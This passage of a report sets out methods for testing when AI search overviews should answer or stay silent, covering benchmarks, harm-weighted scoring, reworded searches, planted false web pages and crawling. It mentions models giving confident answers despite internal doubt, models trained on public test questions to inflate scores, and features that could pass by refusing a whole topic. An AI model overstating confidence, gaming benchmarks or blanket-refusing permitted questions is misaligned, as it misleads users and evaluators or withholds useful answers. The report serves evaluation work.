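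| Feature B | 294 | 6 | 700 | 294 − 18 + 420 = 696 | 294 − 54 + 420 = 660 |
| No AI answers | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |

If L is 3, A is better because its extra right answers outweigh its extra errors. If L is 9, B is better, and A does more harm than good even though 95% of its answers are right.

### What existing tests reward

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some have a false premise or depend on opinion, and others leave out an essential detail. For example, nobody can work out a dog's prednisone dose at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight.

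AbstentionBench's main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Among models from 2024 and 2025, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions about unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can recognise an unsolvable problem and still fail to abstain. Testers should therefore grade the text that readers see rather than the hidden reasoning. There appear to be no published AbstentionBench scores for the leading models of late 2026.

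A test of overviews should measure both recall and precision, the share of abstentions that were justified. A system that never answers gets perfect recall, and a search page can go silent much more easily than a chatbot can. Kirichenko and colleagues measured both but concentrated on recall because precision was generally high. A test of overviews should also count hedged answers separately. AbstentionBench treats an answer with a caveat as an abstention, but an overview with a caveat still pushes the links down the page.

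Other benchmarks deduct points for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave models 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, with no access to the web. The score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Abstentions and partly right answers score 0. Only three of the 36 models scored above 0, so a model that never answered would have ranked fourth. The best score was 4.8.

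Scores have risen a lot since then. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a page by Artificial Analysis, the company that created the benchmark, gives results for a harder version from October 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

These scores deduct as much for an error as they award for a right answer, which suits a threshold of 0.5. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a search page with a threshold of 0.90 needs a penalty of 9 for each error. The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 58.6% of the questions right and 4.6% wrong, and that Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. With a penalty of 9, Gemini would score about 17 and Claude about −130, so only Gemini would do better than silence, which scores 0. That is progress, since all four models in Kalai and colleagues' test did worse than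 silence at this threshold, though on different questions.

A good benchmark score may come from a different model than the one readers see. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) notes that Google was offering Carbon only to selected users when the model took the lead. Because the test excludes web search, it also can't measure how well a model handles misleading pages.

AA-Omniscience also has a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model didn't get right, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. A model that answered nothing would have a perfect rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but isn't among the top three on the overall score.

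*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures whether models get easy questions right every time. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four similar questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each question six times and used the results to estimate the chance of getting all four questions right four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. Under this severe standard, a model that gets a question right in five of six runs has only a 5/15, or 33%, chance of being right in all four runs picked from those six.

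The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% for consistency, which required all 16 answers to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google uses for the hardest overview questions, scored 92.5% on single tries and 68.9% for consistency. Images caused most of its failures. The published figures imply that its consistency was about 95% on text-only groups and 50% on groups with images.

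Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of runs, which lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Penalizing refusals is reasonable for simple, harmless questions, but a provider that tuned its overviews to this test would make them answer everything. The scores also aren't everyday error rates, because the researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail.

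A system that never answers would score 100% recall on AbstentionBench, 0 on AA-Omniscience and 0% on Humanity's Last Exam. None of these tests gives credit for the links a search page still shows when its AI feature stays silent.

### Choosing the searches and grading the harm

Testers should use real searches, including bare keywords, bank names and searches with typing errors. Existing audits have relied mostly on questions or on trending searches. A sample of questions can't show whether a feature stays silent when someone only wants a website.

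Two samples of searches are useful. One includes each search in proportion to how often people make it, which shows what a typical reader gets. The other counts each distinct search once, which gives more weight to rare ones like the question about eating rocks. Testers can add searches about health, money and named people, as long as they correct for the additions when they calculate overall rates.

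They should then report coverage and selective risk separately for each level of harm. Suppose feature A gives 500 answers on everyday matters, with 20 errors, and 100 on health, with 10 errors. If L is 3 for everyday matters and 9 for health, the everyday answers score 120 points more than the links would have, and the health answers score 60 points less. The feature adds 60 points overall, but it would add 120 if it stayed silent on health.

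Grading each error is better than assigning one level of harm to a whole topic, since a mistake in a health answer can be trivial. In HealthBench, for example, doctors gave individual claims between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli and colleagues quote a criterion that deducts 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

The most harmful errors may be too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. Testers would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no dangerous errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000. They can look for such errors more efficiently by concentrating on searches where a mistake would be dangerous.

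### Rewording the search

After Google removed its overviews for two liver-test searches, other wordings still produced them. A test should therefore include several versions of each search where the feature should stay silent, and run each version more than once. These should include abbreviations, bare keywords and misspellings as well as full sentences.

Kelly and colleagues' results show that testing only one wording of a question can miss many errors. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-question groups with any wrong answer had errors on only one question. Different models also tended to fail on the same version, so wordings that make one company's feature fail are worth trying on another's. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question.

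Suppose a feature stays silent on 98% of attempts. If the failures are scattered at random, the chance of 16 silences in a row is about 72%. If the failures all come from one wording in 50, that wording fails every time and the other 49 never fail. The average is 98% in both cases, so testers should publish the results for each wording. A failure on one wording suggests that the provider has blocked particular phrases and missed one.

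Testers who reword a search have to check that the new wording doesn't change what the feature should do. For example, "Normal liver test range for a woman of 70" supplies some of the context that the original search lacked, so an answer might be appropriate. Kelly and colleagues removed 115 of 251 groups after checking them for ambiguity, wrong answer keys, grading problems and rewordings that altered the task.

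A feature could pass the rewording test by refusing to answer anything on the topic. To catch this, testers can pair each search with a similar one that deserves an answer. For example, they can pair "how many eggs do tigers lay", which has a false premise, with "how many cubs do tigers have". Kirichenko and colleagues made pairs like this by deleting the background information from mathematics and science questions, which made the edited versions unanswerable. Testers can also check whether a model's decision holds when the question is turned into its negative, as Artificial Analysis does. An overview shouldn't call a food safe in reply to one search and unsafe in reply to the opposite one.

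### Counting what silence costs

To estimate how many useful answers a feature withholds, the provider can take a random sample of searches where the feature stayed silent, have it write answers anyway, and grade them for accuracy and usefulness without showing them to users.

In the example, suppose that all 300 searches B answered are among the 600 that A answered, and that both features gave the same answers to them. A's other 300 answers, 276 right and 24 wrong, then show part of what B withheld. B gave up 11.5 right answers for each error it avoided. At a threshold of 0.90 (L = 3), avoiding one error is worth giving up 9 right answers, so B withholds too much. At 0.96 (L = 9), avoiding one error is worth giving up 24, so B should withhold these answers.

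A feature can abstain the right number of times but on the wrong searches. Moon tests for this by comparing a model's abstentions with those a confidence score would produce at the same abstention rate. If the model withholds more correct answers than the score would, its abstentions are poorly chosen, whatever the rate. A provider could compare its current gate with a proposed one in the same way.

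### Comparing the page with and without the answer

The value of 0.6 for the links is an assumption, and the result can depend on it. In the earlier example where mistakes on web pages are as harmful as mistakes in overviews, the links are worth 0 when L is 9. Feature A then scores 300, B scores 240 and having no feature scores 0, so A is now the best of the three options, though it did worse than having no feature when the links were worth 0.6.

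Randomly hiding overviews can replace this assumption with a measurement. Agarwal and Sen hid them from some searchers at random, but measured clicks and satisfaction rather than what people believed. A provider could hide overviews on a small random share of searches, then invite people who were and weren't shown one to answer a question about what they had looked up. The comparison should include everyone whose search would have produced an overview, even those who ignored it, because people who read overviews may differ from people who skip them.

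If 90% of people get the right answer from the links and 93% get it with the overview, a study needs about 1,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some participants will have read a wrong answer, so researchers should correct any dangerous mistake before participants leave.

### Planting false pages

Ordinary searches rarely turn up a deliberate deception like the invented football career, so testers have to create some. They can make up a person or product, put a false claim about it on one page, then on three, then on ten, and record when the overview starts to repeat it. They can also add an official list that contradicts the claim and see whether the answer disappears. The test should include real but little-known people too, because a feature that gives no answer about anyone obscure would otherwise pass.

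A provider can safely test the feature on pages containing made-up claims in a private copy of its index. Outside testers have to put the pages on the public web, where people may believe them and AI developers may collect them as training data. These testers should use only harmless claims and take the pages down afterwards, although copies may remain elsewhere.

### Repeating the test when the model changes

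Artificial Analysis counted four new models from Google DeepMind in seven weeks (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Not every new model is used to write overviews, but one that is can make earlier results out of date, as Oumi's test showed.

A full test every few weeks may be impractical. The provider could instead run a short, fixed set of searches before each change, and run the full test less often, with fresh searches. It can also run the old and new models on the same searches on the same day. Outsiders can only compare results from before and after a change, and the web pages and the news may have changed in between.

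Most of the fixed searches should stay private so that developers can't train a model to pass them. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. A model that did much better on the public questions might have learned them in training.

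### What outsiders can do by crawling

Xu and colleagues have released the code for their crawler, a program that runs searches automatically and saves the results. It typed each search one character at a time, with random pauses, to look less like a program. When Google displayed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block programs, the crawler tried again later, up to 20 times. It found overviews by looking for their icon and label, because Google keeps changing the code of its results page.

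Crawling works well for measuring trigger rates and checking visible answers. But a crawler with an empty browser history and one location can't show what overviews look like to a child with a school account or to someone in another country. It also can't capture most of what the system withheld. The closest substitute is to grade AI Mode's answer to the same search, but AI Mode may use a stronger model.

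| What to measure | What outsiders can do | What the provider can add |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Run chosen searches and record when an overview appears | How often people make each search |
| Selective risk | Grade the visible answers | Answers shown to signed-in users |
| Useful answers withheld | Grade AI Mode's answers as a rough guide | Grade the system's own unseen answers |
| Effect on readers | Hide overviews from volunteers | Hide them from a random sample of all users |
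| Reason for silence | Compare searches that differ in one respect | Records of which check blocked the answer |
| Calibration | Nothing, without the confidence scores | Compare the scores with graded answers |

Researchers can't crawl other people's notifications, but they could write an app that sends old news headlines to a test phone, then compare each summary with the original. They would know the right answer in advance, so this test might be easier to grade than a test of search.

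### Cost, privacy and the choice of harm weights

Testing takes many searches because a few errors can decide the result. With L at 9, feature A scores 60 points below no feature on 1,000 searches, but the margin of error is about 105 points either way. Being reasonably sure that A does harm would take roughly 3,000 searches. Grading takes even more work. Agnoli and colleagues had 41,180 criteria, too many to apply by hand, and their own coders had no clinical training.

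AI graders are cheaper, but even a good one can distort a low error rate. Moon's main grader agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1% of a random sample of replies. Suppose a grader misjudges 3% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones. It would mark about 15 of feature B's 300 answers as wrong, when only 6 are, so B's error rate would look like 5% instead of 2%. People can correct most of this distortion by rechecking those 15. Costs on this scale are small for a company with billions of users but could be a burden for a small search engine.

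Privacy is a harder problem, because searches can reveal an illness, a debt or a person's name even when they aren't linked to an account. Leaving out rare searches would protect people, but it would also remove many of the searches on which overviews are most likely to fail. Volunteers could share their searches, but they may avoid embarrassing ones during the study. It might be better for independent auditors to work inside the company and publish only totals. The public would have to trust the auditors, but outside crawls could check their results. If auditors reported an error rate of 2% and a crawl of similar searches showed 10%, the company would have to explain the difference.

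Harm weights can be manipulated. A provider benefits from a low value of L, its critics may prefer a high one, and no agreed scale exists. HealthBench doesn't include risk ratings for its questions, so Agnoli and colleagues sorted the questions into risk levels themselves. They also reported results for each of the original themes, so readers who disagree can group the themes differently.

Testers can fix the weights before they see any results, and publish how many answers were right, wrong and withheld so that anyone can apply other weights. They can also report the weights at which the best choice changes. With the links worth 0.6, feature A is best if L is below 4, B is best if L is between 4 and 19, and having neither feature is best if L is above 19. People who put L at 6 and at 15 would both choose B, so they don't need to agree on L. But someone who puts it at 3 would choose A and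 someone who puts it at 5 would choose B, and further testing of accuracy wouldn't resolve their disagreement.
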